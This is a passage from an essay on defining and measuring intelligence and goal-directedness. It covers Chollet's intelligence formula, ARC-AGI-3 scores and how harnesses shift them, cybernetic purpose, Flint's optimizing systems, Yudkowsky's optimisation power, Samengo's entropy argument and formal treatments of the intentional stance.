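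The other way is to supply training data. A program could use a table that pairs a huge number of game situations with good moves. When a new situation comes up, it finds the most similar one in the table and copies its move. With enough entries, the program can play any video game for which its developer can generate unlimited data, but it can still handle only situations close to the stored ones. Chollet thought that the deep learning systems of 2019 worked similarly. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of its release to the public, people well below champion level found reliable ways to beat it.

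So high skill isn't sufficient for intelligence. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, doubts that learning efficiency is all there is to intelligence, though he finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is one manifestation of it. Chen objects that children learn faster than adults, so the definition implies that people become less intelligent as they grow up. Chollet could accept part of this, since his target is what psychologists call fluid intelligence, the ability to handle new problems, rather than accumulated skills and knowledge.

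### The formula, term by term

In Chollet's setup, a task presents situations and has a scoring function that gives each response a number. The system being measured writes a "skill program" that produces the responses, much as a training algorithm produces a network that plays one game. During training, the system gets feedback and rewrites the program. The examiner then freezes the last version and tests it on new situations, and the program's average total score is its skill.

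With slightly simplified notation, the intelligence of a system over a scope of tasks $T$ is

$$I = \operatorname*{Avg}_{T}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\,\frac{GD}{P+E}\right].$$

Here $\theta_T$ is the level of skill at which the task counts as solved, and $\omega_T$ is the value the examiner places on solving it. $C$ is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of training, and $p_C$ is its probability. The sum includes only curricula that bring the system up to $\theta_T$, so a system that sometimes fails to reach that level loses credit.

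The other three terms are $P$ for priors, $E$ for experience and $GD$ for generalisation difficulty. Chollet measures all three with Kolmogorov complexity. Let $S$ be the shortest program that solves the task, $A$ the system before training, and $K(S \mid A)$ the length of the shortest program that produces $S$ when it has $A$ to draw on. Priors are the share of the solution that the system starts with:

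$$P = \frac{K(S) - K(S \mid A)}{K(S)}.$$

Only relevant knowledge counts, so a chess program pays almost no penalty for also containing an encyclopedia.

Experience is the relevant new information that training offers. If $A_t$ is the system at step $t$ and $d_t$ is the data it receives,

$$E = \frac{1}{K(S)}\sum_t \bigl[K(S \mid A_t) - K(S \mid A_t, d_t)\bigr].$$

Each bracketed term is the amount by which a perfect learner could shorten what remains to be found. Noise and information the system has already learned add nothing to it.

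Generalisation difficulty compares the solution with $R$, the shortest program that would have done best on the training situations:

$$GD = \frac{K(S \mid R, A)}{K(S)}.$$

The formula gives the share of the solution that $R$ and $A$ leave unexplained. Chollet's text describes it as the share they explain, but the rest of his argument relies on the formula's version. His example uses points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 has the label "false" and 0.15 has the label "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero", which fails on the next point, −0.1, whose label is "true". A program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. That program is longer, but it handles new situations better. When the shortest rule for the training data also works afterwards, $GD$ is zero and solving the task adds nothing to the system's score.

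Chollet compares a fast learner, who absorbs a course in ten steps, with a slow one, who needs a hundred steps of the same course to reach the same point. Suppose the solution is 100 bits long and both learners start with 20 of those bits, so $P = 0.2$. The course has ten lessons that supply eight bits each, and it runs ten times.

The fast learner absorbs each lesson on the first hearing. After ten steps the course contains nothing new for it, so $E = 80/100 = 0.8$ however long the course lasts. The slow learner absorbs a lesson only on the tenth hearing. Every hearing contains eight bits that it still lacks, so $E = 800/100 = 8$. If $GD$ is 0.5 for both, the fast learner scores $0.5/(0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5$ and the slow one scores $0.5/(0.2 + 8) \approx 0.06$. The fast learner's score is about eight times as high, although both end up equally skilled.

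Suppose a third learner starts with 95 of the 100 bits and quickly picks up the other five. Its score is low because only five bits are missing, so $GD$ can't exceed 0.05. The denominator doesn't lower the score, since the learner's priors and experience also add up to 1. A chess program that learns nothing between games is the extreme case. It starts with the whole solution, so its $GD$ at chess is zero, which makes its score zero whatever its rating.

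Chen also raises the difficulty that learning curves can cross. One student learns quickly up to 90 per cent mastery and then slows down, while another starts slowly but does better beyond that point. With Chollet's threshold, any given comparison has a winner, but the winner may be different at 80 per cent and at 99 per cent, and he describes the threshold as subjective.

### Where the goals are

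The scoring function determines which responses are better, so every task has a goal. The examiner also chooses the threshold $\theta_T$ and the value $\omega_T$, which Chollet calls the "subjective frame of reference" of his definition. He assumes that the system aims to write highly skilled programs and says he does "not attempt to model why" it should.

The examiner also chooses the scope. Legg and Hutter tried to measure intelligence on one absolute scale that covers every computable environment, but Chollet thinks intelligence only makes sense relative to a stated range of tasks. He compares it to physical fitness. People who run well tend to swim well too, so fitness is fairly general, yet no human body is fit for the surface of Venus. Human thinking has similar limits. People are very good at finding a short route through a small set of points, but when asked for the longest route,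 they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. How intelligent humans appear therefore depends on which of these problems the scope includes.

Chollet recommends choosing human tasks and acknowledges that this is anthropocentric. He also notes that markets and biological evolution meet widely accepted definitions of intelligence, and that people don't call them intelligent because they aren't human enough. In effect, he accepts and defends having an observer supply the goal. This is reasonable for building and comparing AI systems, but it doesn't give a physicist a way to tell which physical systems are intelligent before someone has chosen the tasks.

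### ARC-AGI-3 and its hidden goals

Chollet turned the definition into a series of tests. Each puzzle in the first test, from 2019, shows about three before-and-after pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Giving so few examples limits experience. The test limits priors by assuming only "core knowledge", the small set of ideas that some psychologists think humans are born with, such as that objects persist and that some objects pursue goals.

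The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of 135 small games, of which 25 are public. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, click on a cell or undo a move. The player gets no explanation of what the shapes are or what the keys do.

According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the agent is "never told the objective", although the instructions that the foundation sent to every model at launch include the sentence "Your goal is to win." The two statements are compatible because the model is told to win but has to discover what counts as winning in each game. It gets confirmation only when it meets the hidden condition and the level ends.

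The foundation lists goal-setting among the abilities it tests, and writes that the agent must decide what to aim for partly from its "own intrinsic drive". This seems too strong. A player with its own drive to arrange the shapes symmetrically, for example, would score zero unless symmetry happened to win the game. The designer chooses the goal and hides it, and the games test whether a system can find it, which is harder and more interesting than following instructions.

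If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the AI takes $a$, the AI scores $(h/a)^2$, up to a maximum of 115 per cent. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 per cent. An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels count for more. Reasoning and tool calls don't count as actions, because they don't change the state of the game.

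*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), an earlier report on the project, equates action efficiency with learning efficiency. Action efficiency is a rough proxy for Chollet's $E$, because it counts moves instead of the relevant information they bring, and a move that carries out a finished plan counts as much as one that explores.

The choice of baseline matters too. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that the baseline at launch was the second-best of ten human players. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37 per cent, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had 0.25 per cent. By April the foundation had switched to roughly the median player who finished the level, and its revised paper put Opus 4.6 first with 0.50 per cent and Gemini second with 0.40 per cent.

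Scores then rose quickly, and in July Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. ARC Prize credited better reasoning, but The Decoder pointed out that Anthropic had developed Opus 5 after the format became public and could have trained it on similar puzzles. Opus 5 showed a much smaller improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. This pattern fits the explanation that training on similar puzzles raised its score, but doesn't prove it.

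The foundation had already seen something similar in its older tests. Google's Gemini 3 used the correct numbering of the puzzle colours in its reasoning, though nobody had given it the numbering or mentioned the test by name. ARC-AGI-3 keeps letters and familiar objects out of its games, but its score has no term for what a model learned beforehand, which Chollet's formula would count under $P$.

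### One model, two scores

In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on its harness, the software around the model. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) lists what the harness controls in these games, including the model's memory, its tools, and how often the software calls the model. The benchmark leaves these choices open.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model keeps. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed. ARC Prize ran both at several reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts.

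| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The Next Web also warns against the widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, because the lower figure came from the Standard harness.

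Sol's score had changed in the same way. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a July test in which the company kept the model's reasoning between moves and condensed old context. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 38.3 per cent, compared with 7.8 per cent in the official harness. This is nearly a fivefold increase rather than a threefold one, so OpenAI's title may refer to a different set of games.

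Each score measures a model together with some software, because a model can't make a move unless something shows it the grid and passes on its reply. The adapter arguably gives a fairer comparison with people, since a human player doesn't have to forget their reasoning after every move and rely on notes. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, since they all get the same interface. In either case, an observer has to decide whether the software is part of the agent or part of its environment.

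That line also shifts over time. The foundation notes that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, began as an outside technique applied to OpenAI's GPT-3 and later became part of the company's o1 model. The foundation's policy has changed too. In April it planned to report official scores without a harness, but since September it has reported scores both with and without one.

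Some harnesses contain much more than memory. To show how little a score on the public games means, the foundation released a harness that gets 100 per cent on all of them by replaying human moves. A harness that Duke University researchers built around a few of the games raised Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another. Responding to OpenAI's July results, Chollet said that harnesses with knowledge of the benchmark are now off limits, while general settings that every customer can use are acceptable, as The Decoder reported. His formula would make a similar distinction. If the boundary includes the harness, a recording of the winning moves puts the whole solution into $P$ and reduces $GD$ to zero, whereas general-purpose memory contains hardly any of the solution.

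With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. Other measures of efficiency would give a different ranking. The 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while ARC Prize estimates that a human brain uses about 0.07 cents' worth of electricity per game. A company's price doesn't directly measure energy use, but the gap is so large that humans probably still use less energy, which Chollet mentions as a possible extra term in his definition.

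A later paper, *VISTA* (October 2026), runs Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol through a visual harness on the 25 public games. The foundation excludes these games from its official results because they are easier and developers can study them.

### Priors and experience in a thermostat and a bacterium

The thermostat's priors are its switching rule. For the task of keeping a room near 20 °C, the rule is already the whole solution, so $P = 1$, $E = 0$, $GD = 0$ and the score is zero. If somebody wires the thermostat to an air conditioner and leaves the task unchanged, every reading provides relevant information, because it shows that the room gets colder when the switch goes on. The thermostat never uses this information, so its experience grows without bringing it closer to a solution, and the task adds nothing to its score.

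The ball also scores zero on Chollet's measure, and for a better reason than under most goal-based definitions. Even if an observer declares that the ball's goal is to reach the bottom, its starting state and the laws of motion already guarantee that it will, so it has nothing left to learn and earns no credit for reaching it.

The bacterium is harder to score. Its rule for tumbling less often when sugar levels rise is in its genes, and Chollet describes DNA as a store of stable facts about the environment, built up slowly by evolution. On this view the rule is a prior. It is less clear how to classify the bacterium's chemical trace of recent sugar levels. Chollet distinguishes a skill program's working memory from changes to the system that generates the program, and counts only the latter as learning. In the bacterium both would be molecules in the same cell, and an observer would have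 to decide which kind the trace is. If the observer treats the whole lineage as the system instead of one cell, the genetic rule is no longer a prior but something the lineage learned through the deaths of a great many bacteria.

These quantities are also hard to measure. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, and Gurevich points out that no computable function even stays within a fixed distance of it. He also shows that the results depend on the choice of programming language, as they did for universal intelligence. Suppose the solution takes 100 bits and 1 bit of it remains unexplained, so that $GD$ is 0.01. In a language that adds a million bits to both figures, $GD$ becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost exactly 1. By the same arithmetic, priors of 0.8 would fall below 0.0001. Gurevich grants that people could agree on a suitable language in advance, but he thinks the mathematics is more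 useful to Chollet as inspiration than as a foundation. Chollet himself calls it impractical to quantify prior knowledge fully, and recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, which is feasible for two AI models but hardly for a thermostat and a bacterium.

An experimenter could still measure a physical quantity, such as the mutual information between the sugar around the bacterium and the bacterium's chemical trace. This would show how much the cell registers about its surroundings, but how much of that information is experience in Chollet's sense depends on the task. The measurement would be the same whether the task was finding sugar, where the information is relevant, or avoiding heat, where it isn't.

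## Goals read off behaviour that keeps reaching the same end

Universal intelligence and Chollet's measure both require somebody to specify what counts as success before anyone can score a system. Another approach is to watch the system for an end that it reaches from many starting points, despite interference. An observer could call that end the system's goal without asking what anybody wants. A physicist could then derive goals from states and dynamics, as with temperature, and the objection that physical systems have no goals would fail.

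### Purpose as feedback

The engineering version of this idea came out of the Second World War. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces it to an anti-aircraft predictor that the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build to forecast where an enemy plane would be when a shell arrived. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) then proposed classifying the behaviour of any object, living or not, by its inputs and outputs alone.

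"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) calls behaviour active if the object supplies the energy for its output. Behaviour is passive if the energy comes straight from the input, as with a thrown stone, or stays outside the object, as with a soaring bird. Active behaviour is purposeful if one can interpret it as directed towards a final condition. A clock's movement is orderly but not purposeful, because it isn't directed towards any final condition. Purposeful behaviour is teleological if negative feedback controls it, so that the object's remaining distance from the goal determines the next correction. The behaviour of a torpedo that homes in on its target is active, purposeful and teleological.

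Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that their definition of purpose is vague and "operationally largely meaningless". Adding feedback makes the definition more precise and removes an old complaint that teleology makes a later event the cause of an earlier one. The torpedo's present error causes each turn of its rudder, so nothing acts backwards in time.

Requiring feedback alone doesn't exclude the ball in a bowl. The equation for the ball's motion also describes a motor that pushes a pointer back towards a mark with a force proportional to the error, plus some damping to stop it overshooting. If someone hid the ball and the motor in two boxes and showed only the movement of a pointer for each, nobody could tell which was which. The requirement that behaviour be active does exclude the ball, because its energy comes from whoever lifted it up the side.

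By the same requirement, a thermostat by itself is passive and has no purpose, because the heater's energy comes from outside it, just as the wind's energy comes from outside the soaring bird. A thermostat together with a boiler and a full tank of fuel is active, so whether there is a purpose depends on the system boundary. The bacterium meets the requirement because it swims on its own stored energy. The 1943 paper classes similar movements by an amoeba as purposeful but not predictive, since the amoeba follows a source without anticipating where the source will go next. A cat that runs to where the mouse is going to be shows first-order prediction, and throwing a stone at a moving target requires second-order prediction. These orders of prediction are the closest the classification comes to a scale of intelligence.

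A philosopher criticised the 1943 paper in the same journal in 1950. *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (Rosenblueth and Wiener, 1950) replied that year, and the critic remarked in a rejoinder that people don't need to watch their own behaviour to find out what their purposes are. The 1943 paper had already described the purpose of a voluntary act as a physiological fact, not a matter of interpretation. In one of its examples, a patient with a damaged cerebellum tries to lift a glass of water to his mouth, but his hand swings more and more widely as the glass gets closer, and the water spills. An observer who took the final state to be the goal would conclude that he wanted to spill it. Someone who searches the house for keys that are in the car also has a purpose, although no signal from the keys reaches the searcher.

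Castelfranchi (2014), in *For a science of layered mechanisms*, handles such cases by treating a goal as an internal representation that controls action, distinct from the external function the action happens to serve. For example, whether a gift that leaves the giver worse off and benefits somebody else is altruistic depends on which expected result motivated the giver. Such goals could still be physical, but finding them would mean examining the brain or the program. They would also be much rarer than feedback, and the ball would not have one.

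### The filings and the frog

In 1890 the psychologist William James proposed a test for a mind that uses only behaviour, which is whether a thing pursues an end and chooses the means to reach it. Iron filings fly towards a nearby magnet, but if a card covers the poles, they stay pressed against the card and never go round its edge. When a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs it or finds some other way to reach her. Romeo's end stays the same while his path changes as required, whereas the filings follow a fixed path that leads to the magnet only if nothing is in the way.

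He also described experiments that applied this test to damaged frogs. If an experimenter puts acid on a headless frog's right knee, the frog wipes it off with its right foot. If that foot is then amputated, the frog often uses the left one. The physiologist Friedrich Goltz removed only the cerebral hemispheres and trapped the frogs in water under an inverted glass bell. A frog would swim up until the glass stopped it, then often swim back down and escape under the rim. Air bubbles trapped the same way stay where they are. Both experiments block the animal's usual route and check whether it still reaches the same end. Goltz's test is harder because the frog has to start by moving away from the air it needs.

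In *Mind Everywhere*, Levin and Resnik (2026) adopt James's criterion and define intelligence as the capacity to achieve a goal by different means. Intelligence comes in degrees. The highest forms involve consciousness and problem-solving, but the lowest need only persistence and some flexibility, so a home thermostat counts as an agent. Levin and Resnik say that a system has a goal whenever tools designed for goal-directed systems, such as control theory and behavioural science, work well for predicting and controlling it. They would say that a human embryo has the goal of becoming a child even if it dies early, which suggests that the goal is identified from what embryos usually do, not from a single case.

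Levin and Resnik take much of their evidence from biology. In one experiment they cite, Murugan and colleagues applied a stimulus to the site of a lost vertebrate leg for the first 24 hours, and the leg regrew over the next year and a half. Nobody had to direct individual cells or genes during that time. Levin and Resnik argue that a large result from a brief, simple trigger is a sign of the cells' own problem-solving ability, and that the ratio of result to effort indicates how much of that ability a system has.

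The ratio is weak evidence of intelligence in James's sense, because a match dropped in a dry forest also has a large effect for little effort. As Levin and Resnik describe it, the experiment shows that a leg can regrow with little outside control, but not that cells find another route when something blocks the usual one. Testing that would take an experiment more like Goltz's, in which someone damages or rearranges the new tissue partway through and checks whether a normal leg still forms. Levin and Resnik would presumably agree, since they recommend disturbing a system as the best way to detect agency, though they also call such detection fallible and dependent on the observer.

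An observer also has to judge what counts as "different means". No two descents of the ball are alike atom by atom, and a ball released on the left takes a different path from one released on the right. A ball that hits a thin peg bounces off and still reaches the bottom, but a wide barrier would stop it. The number of means the ball has therefore depends on how finely the observer describes its motion and which obstacles the observer tries.

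### Basins and targets

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) expresses the same idea in terms of dynamical systems. It defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from anywhere in a broad basin of attraction to a much smaller set of target configurations, even if something disturbs it on the way. A basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to the same final state (*When is a basin of attraction like an octopus?*, Santa Fe Institute, 2021). A pendulum, for instance, ends at its lowest point wherever it starts. Flint's definition applies to a whole physical system, so it doesn't require dividing the system into agent and environment.

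Flint's example is a short program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with a guess $x$ and repeatedly replaces it with

$$x - 0.004\,x\,(x^2 - 2).$$

If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the program can still converge on 1.414. But if the new value is −1, it converges on −1.414, and if the new value is 30, the guesses grow without limit, so Flint's statement that the initial guess can be any number isn't quite right. Anyone can check which values lead to 1.414 by running the program, and the result does not depend on what the programmer wanted.

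The definition excludes several systems that come to rest or stay where they are. Moving one of the balls rolling around a billiard table changes where they all end up. A satellite pushed into a new orbit stays there. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't bring back a molecule that is already outside, so the target set is as large as the basin. A team of builders shut in with materials and a blueprint qualifies, because they will rebuild a wall knocked down overnight. A tree that grows back from its stump also qualifies, even though no particular part of the tree does the optimising.

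Flint says explicitly that a ball in a valley also qualifies. Measuring what the ball achieves helps in judging whether that is a serious problem.

### Optimisation power in bits

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, measures how small a target a system hits. An observer ranks the possible outcomes by the system's preferences and counts those at least as good as the one it reached:

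$$\text{optimisation power} = -\log_2 \frac{\text{number of outcomes at least as good}}{\text{number of possible outcomes}}.$$

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of a system that achieves the second-best of eight outcomes. The fraction of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved is 2/8, so the system's optimisation power is 2 bits.

Suppose the bowl is a metre across, lower positions rank higher, and the ball ends 5 mm from the centre. Along a line through the centre, 1 cm out of 100 ranks at least as high as the ball's position. That is 1 per cent of the positions, which gives a score of 6.6 bits. If we count by area seen from above instead, those positions form a circle with a radius of 5 mm, which covers a ten-thousandth of the bowl and gives 13.3 bits. The score also rises as friction brings the ball to rest, by one bit along the line each time the remaining distance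 to the centre halves.

Suppose the thermostat's possible outcomes are all temperatures from 0 to 40 °C, ranked by how close they are to 20 °C. A room at 19 or 21 °C is in the best 5 per cent, which gives 4.3 bits, a lower score than the ball's. If the ranking is reversed, so that temperatures further from 20 °C are better, 95 per cent of outcomes are at least as good and the same behaviour scores 0.07 bits.

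Someone must therefore specify a goal before applying the formula. Yudkowsky suggests using some of the observed behaviour to infer the preferences and the rest to test them. The inference is worthwhile only if assuming a goal makes the overall description of the behaviour shorter. If a coin always lands heads, "it always lands heads" is a complete description, and adding that the coin wants to land heads doesn't shorten it.

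The score depends just as much on the choice of baseline. Counting all outcomes equally is a simple start, but Yudkowsky intends the baseline to represent how probable each outcome would be without optimisation. The ball scores 6.6 bits if the baseline treats every position as equally likely, but zero if it includes gravity and friction, because the ball is then certain to reach the bottom.

The chess program obeys the laws of physics just as the ball does, so if that is a reason to give the ball zero, the program should get zero too. Suppose that random legal moves would beat a particular opponent once in a million games. Against that baseline, a win is worth about 20 bits. But if the baseline includes the program's code and the opponent's replies, the win is as certain as the ball's descent and is worth nothing. In the discussion below the post, Yudkowsky grants that to a sufficiently capable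 mind, chess might look like a pointless exercise that a simple program can solve. A commenter drew the awkward conclusion that a program that plays perfect checkers needs no more optimisation power than water running downhill.

The thermostat's natural passive baseline is the same room with the thermostat disconnected. In a freezing week that room would almost never be near 20 °C, so the thermostat's score would be well above 4.3 bits. In a mild week the room might stay at 20 °C anyway, and the score would be near zero. An experimenter can measure the baseline in either week. The ball allows no similar experiment, because nobody can remove what makes it roll without changing the ball or the bowl. This is a physical difference between the two systems, but a criterion based on it would also exclude the tree, which has no separate part that does the optimising.

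### Whether it matters that the ball qualifies

If a ball has a goal, and reaches it about as well as a thermostat does, the proposal seems trivial. One reply is that optimisation comes in degrees and the ball does very little of it. Flint compares the ball with one in the same valley accompanied by a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. In both systems the ball returns to the bottom if somebody moves it, but only the robot can get it past a barrier built across the slope. Flint concludes that systems vary in how robust they are to disturbance, with no sharp line between those that optimise and those that don't.

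James's variety of means and Flint's robustness are nearly the same here, because getting past a barrier requires another route. Flint adds a third property, retargetability. A system is retargetable if a microscopic change would give it a different target without destroying its tendency to reach one. Changing a few bits in the robot's memory would make it push the ball uphill, but someone would have to reshape the valley to change where the ball comes to rest on its own. Below is one possible version of these tests for the four systems, with retargetability loosened to allow any small change.

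| System | Pushed off course | Usual route blocked | Small change that gives a new target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | rolls back | stops at a wide barrier | none; the bowl needs reshaping |
| Thermostat | heats for longer if a window is open | keeps signalling if the heater fails | turn the dial |
| Bacterium in a sugar gradient | swims back up the gradient on average | may get round by random tumbles | perhaps an altered receptor |
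| Chess program | searches again from the new position | finds another plan | reverse the sign of its evaluation function |

The order looks right, with the ball at the low end and the chess program at the high end. A definition can give a ball a very low score without being flawed, just as a thermometer can give a reading for ice. So the counterexample is harmless if robustness really is a single scale and the ball is near the bottom of it.

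It probably isn't. The robot copes better with barriers, but Flint points out that adding it also makes the system more fragile in some respects. A change to one bit in a critical memory cell can disable the robot, whereas hardly any microscopic change stops a ball from rolling. To say which system is more robust overall, an observer has to decide how much each kind of disturbance counts, and the ball could rank first under some weightings. Universal intelligence had a similar problem, since its ranking depended on the weights of environments. The problem is milder here because people who disagree about the weights could still agree on the result of every individual test.

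A similar difficulty is deciding how much smaller the target must be than the basin. Readers of the post asked whether a system still qualifies if the target has only one state fewer than the basin. One could measure the difference by the logarithm of the ratio between their sizes, as Yudkowsky does with outcomes, but the result would again depend on how the observer counts states.

Robustness also misses some of what people mean by intelligence. A program that finds the minimum of a function by algebra, in one step, doesn't count as an optimizing system because it never converges on anything, while a program that gets the same answer by repeated guessing does count. The definition also doesn't require learning. Bacteria that spread through a population move it towards a small set of states without having to learn anything about it. Flint could fairly reply that the essay defines optimisation,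 not intelligence. In that case, it gives a physical account of having a goal, but a measure of intelligence would need something more.

### Where the ball's history goes

Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, argues that even this account of goals depends on an observer. In goal-directed behaviour, many starting states lead to a few final ones, so the system's entropy falls. Conversely, Samengo claims that whenever a system's entropy falls, an observer can ascribe to the system the goal of reaching its final states. To ascribe a destination to a car, for example, the observer has to know that the car would also arrive there from other starting points and in other traffic, which seeing one journey doesn't establish.

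The fundamental laws of physics are reversible, so two different states of a closed system can never become the same state. If a ball is equally likely to start in any of 100 places in a bowl, its position has an entropy of 6.6 bits. After it settles at the bottom, that entropy is zero. The missing information is now in the motion of molecules in the bowl and the air, which the ball warmed through friction. Someone who knew the state of every molecule could in principle work out where the ball had started, so in a complete description of the ball, bowl and air, nothing has converged and there is no goal.

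Flint asks for physically closed systems, but in a full description of a closed system, no large basin of states shrinks into a small target set. The convergence appears only in the variables an observer tracks, such as the ball's position or the number in the computer's memory.

Samengo's example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that operates a door between two chambers of gas. It lets molecules pass from right to left but never back, until all the gas is on the left. If the system is the gas alone, its entropy has fallen, and one can say that the gas wants to shrink. If the system includes the demon, whose memory now holds a record of where each molecule was, the entropy hasn't changed and the goal disappears. To keep going, the demon must eventually clear its memory, which takes energy and produces waste. Samengo concludes that anything that reaches its goal repeatedly needs a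 kind of metabolism, with ordered inputs such as glucose and disordered outputs such as heat, and that observers create agents by leaving the waste outside the boundary. For example, they count what grows every spring as part of the plant, but not the dirt it leaves every autumn. Samengo also holds that the parts of a system don't know what to do, and that only observers have this knowledge.

That conclusion is stronger than the argument supports. Once an observer has specified the boundary, the variables and the range of starting states, whether entropy falls is a matter of fact, as temperature is. An observer who chooses a boundary has not chosen a goal, and may be surprised by what the system converges on. In this respect, reading goals off behaviour improves on stipulating a reward.

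The greater problem is that falling entropy is too common to identify goals, and it often occurs in the wrong thing. A pond loses entropy as it freezes, so by this standard it has the goal of becoming ice. When the demon sorts the gas, the gas loses entropy, so the goal is assigned to the gas instead of the demon. Similarly, a thermostat narrows the room's temperature from many possible values to a few, but its own one-bit switch needn't lose any entropy. The goal therefore seems to belong to the room. To credit the thermostat, an observer has to show, by disconnecting it, that the room would otherwise behave differently.

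*The Teleological Mechanism* also proposes a fall in entropy as the test of purpose. It adds that the boundary of the region where entropy is measured is a free variable, which the purpose itself has to fix. That makes the test circular, because you would need to know the purpose before you could test for it.

Samengo avoids the circle by appealing to the observer's needs. Observers see a purpose in something that loses entropy only when the source of the order is hidden or too complicated to track, and when assuming a purpose gives good enough predictions. It is easier to assume that a dog wants to bury its bone than to follow every neuron in its brain. The gas seems to want to shrink only as long as the demon works every day. If the demon stops working on weekends, an observer who assumes the gas has this goal will make wrong predictions on those days.

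## The proof that every system can be described as pursuing a goal

Samengo's appeal to good enough predictions is close to Dennett's justification of the intentional stance. Dennett contrasts this stance with the physical stance, which relies on a system's physical properties to predict what it will do, and the design stance, which relies on how somebody designed it to work. An engineer could predict a chess program's next move from the voltages in its chip, or from its search procedure. An opponent who knows neither can still expect it to save its queen by assuming it wants to win.

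Sutton turned this into a definition of a goal-seeking system as one that we understand better through its outcomes than through its mechanisms. Matuschak illustrates it with a thermostat. Someone who lives in the house does best to think of the thermostat as trying to maintain a temperature, but a technician repairing it does better to think about the switch and the wiring. The thermostat therefore has a goal for the resident but not for the technician. If intelligence is an ability to achieve goals, as McCarthy said, then whether the thermostat has any intelligence also depends on which of them is considering it.

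Sutton's definition assumes that there is a goal description for the resident to find useful. Two companion papers work out mathematically which systems have one. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* explains the approach to cognitive scientists, and *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) gives the proofs. Both papers concern when one can consistently treat a system as if it were an agent, and leave open whether a system such as a thermostat truly is one.

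### Goals as imagined worlds

The theorist chooses a finite set of sensor values the system can receive and a finite set of actions it can take, and divides time into steps. McGregor and colleagues then represent the system as a transducer, a policy written one step at a time. A transducer gives the probability of each possible next action. After the system acts and receives a sensor value, the transducer turns into another one, which gives the probabilities for the following action.

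Two transducers are enough to describe everything a thermostat does, though not what it is made of. The first always turns the heater on, and becomes the second after a reading above 21 °C. The second always turns the heater off, and becomes the first again after a reading below 19 °C. The theorist knows the whole policy, including how the thermostat would respond to readings it has never received, so any remaining doubt about its goal can't be due to a lack of data.

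The goal comes from a teleo-environment, an imagined world that takes in the system's actions and returns sensor values. On each step it also produces a signal, either "success" or "nothing", with a probability that can depend on everything that has happened so far. The system never receives this signal, which exists only in the theorist's description. Let $W(\pi, e)$ be the probability that the policy $\pi$ brings about at least one success in the teleo-environment $e$. The policy is optimal for $e$ if

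$$W(\pi, e) \ge W(\pi', e) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi'.$$

In that case, the theorist can consistently describe the system as a perfectly rational agent that believes it lives in $e$ and wants a success. This description doesn't depend on the system's real surroundings. A thermostat unconnected on a bench has the same policy as one in a house, so the theorist can attribute the same goals and beliefs to both.

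### Hopeless worlds and strict ones

A simple proof shows that every system can be described as pursuing a goal. McGregor and colleagues define a "doom" environment in which every policy has zero probability of success. All policies are therefore optimal there, so any system can be described as doing the best it can. Because this description fits every system, it gives no information about any particular one.

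A better description would let us work out what the system does. In the papers, a teleo-environment specifies a policy if that policy is the only optimal one. The papers prove that such a teleo-environment exists for a policy exactly when the policy is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action after the same history.

Random policies fail the test because their chance of success is an average of the chances of the options they choose between, so a random policy is never the only best one. Suppose a system tosses a fair coin to decide whether to go left or right. If going left succeeds 90 per cent of the time and going right 70 per cent, the coin-tosser succeeds 80 per cent of the time and would do better by always going left. If both succeed 80 per cent of the time, tossing the coin is exactly as good as always going left or always going right.

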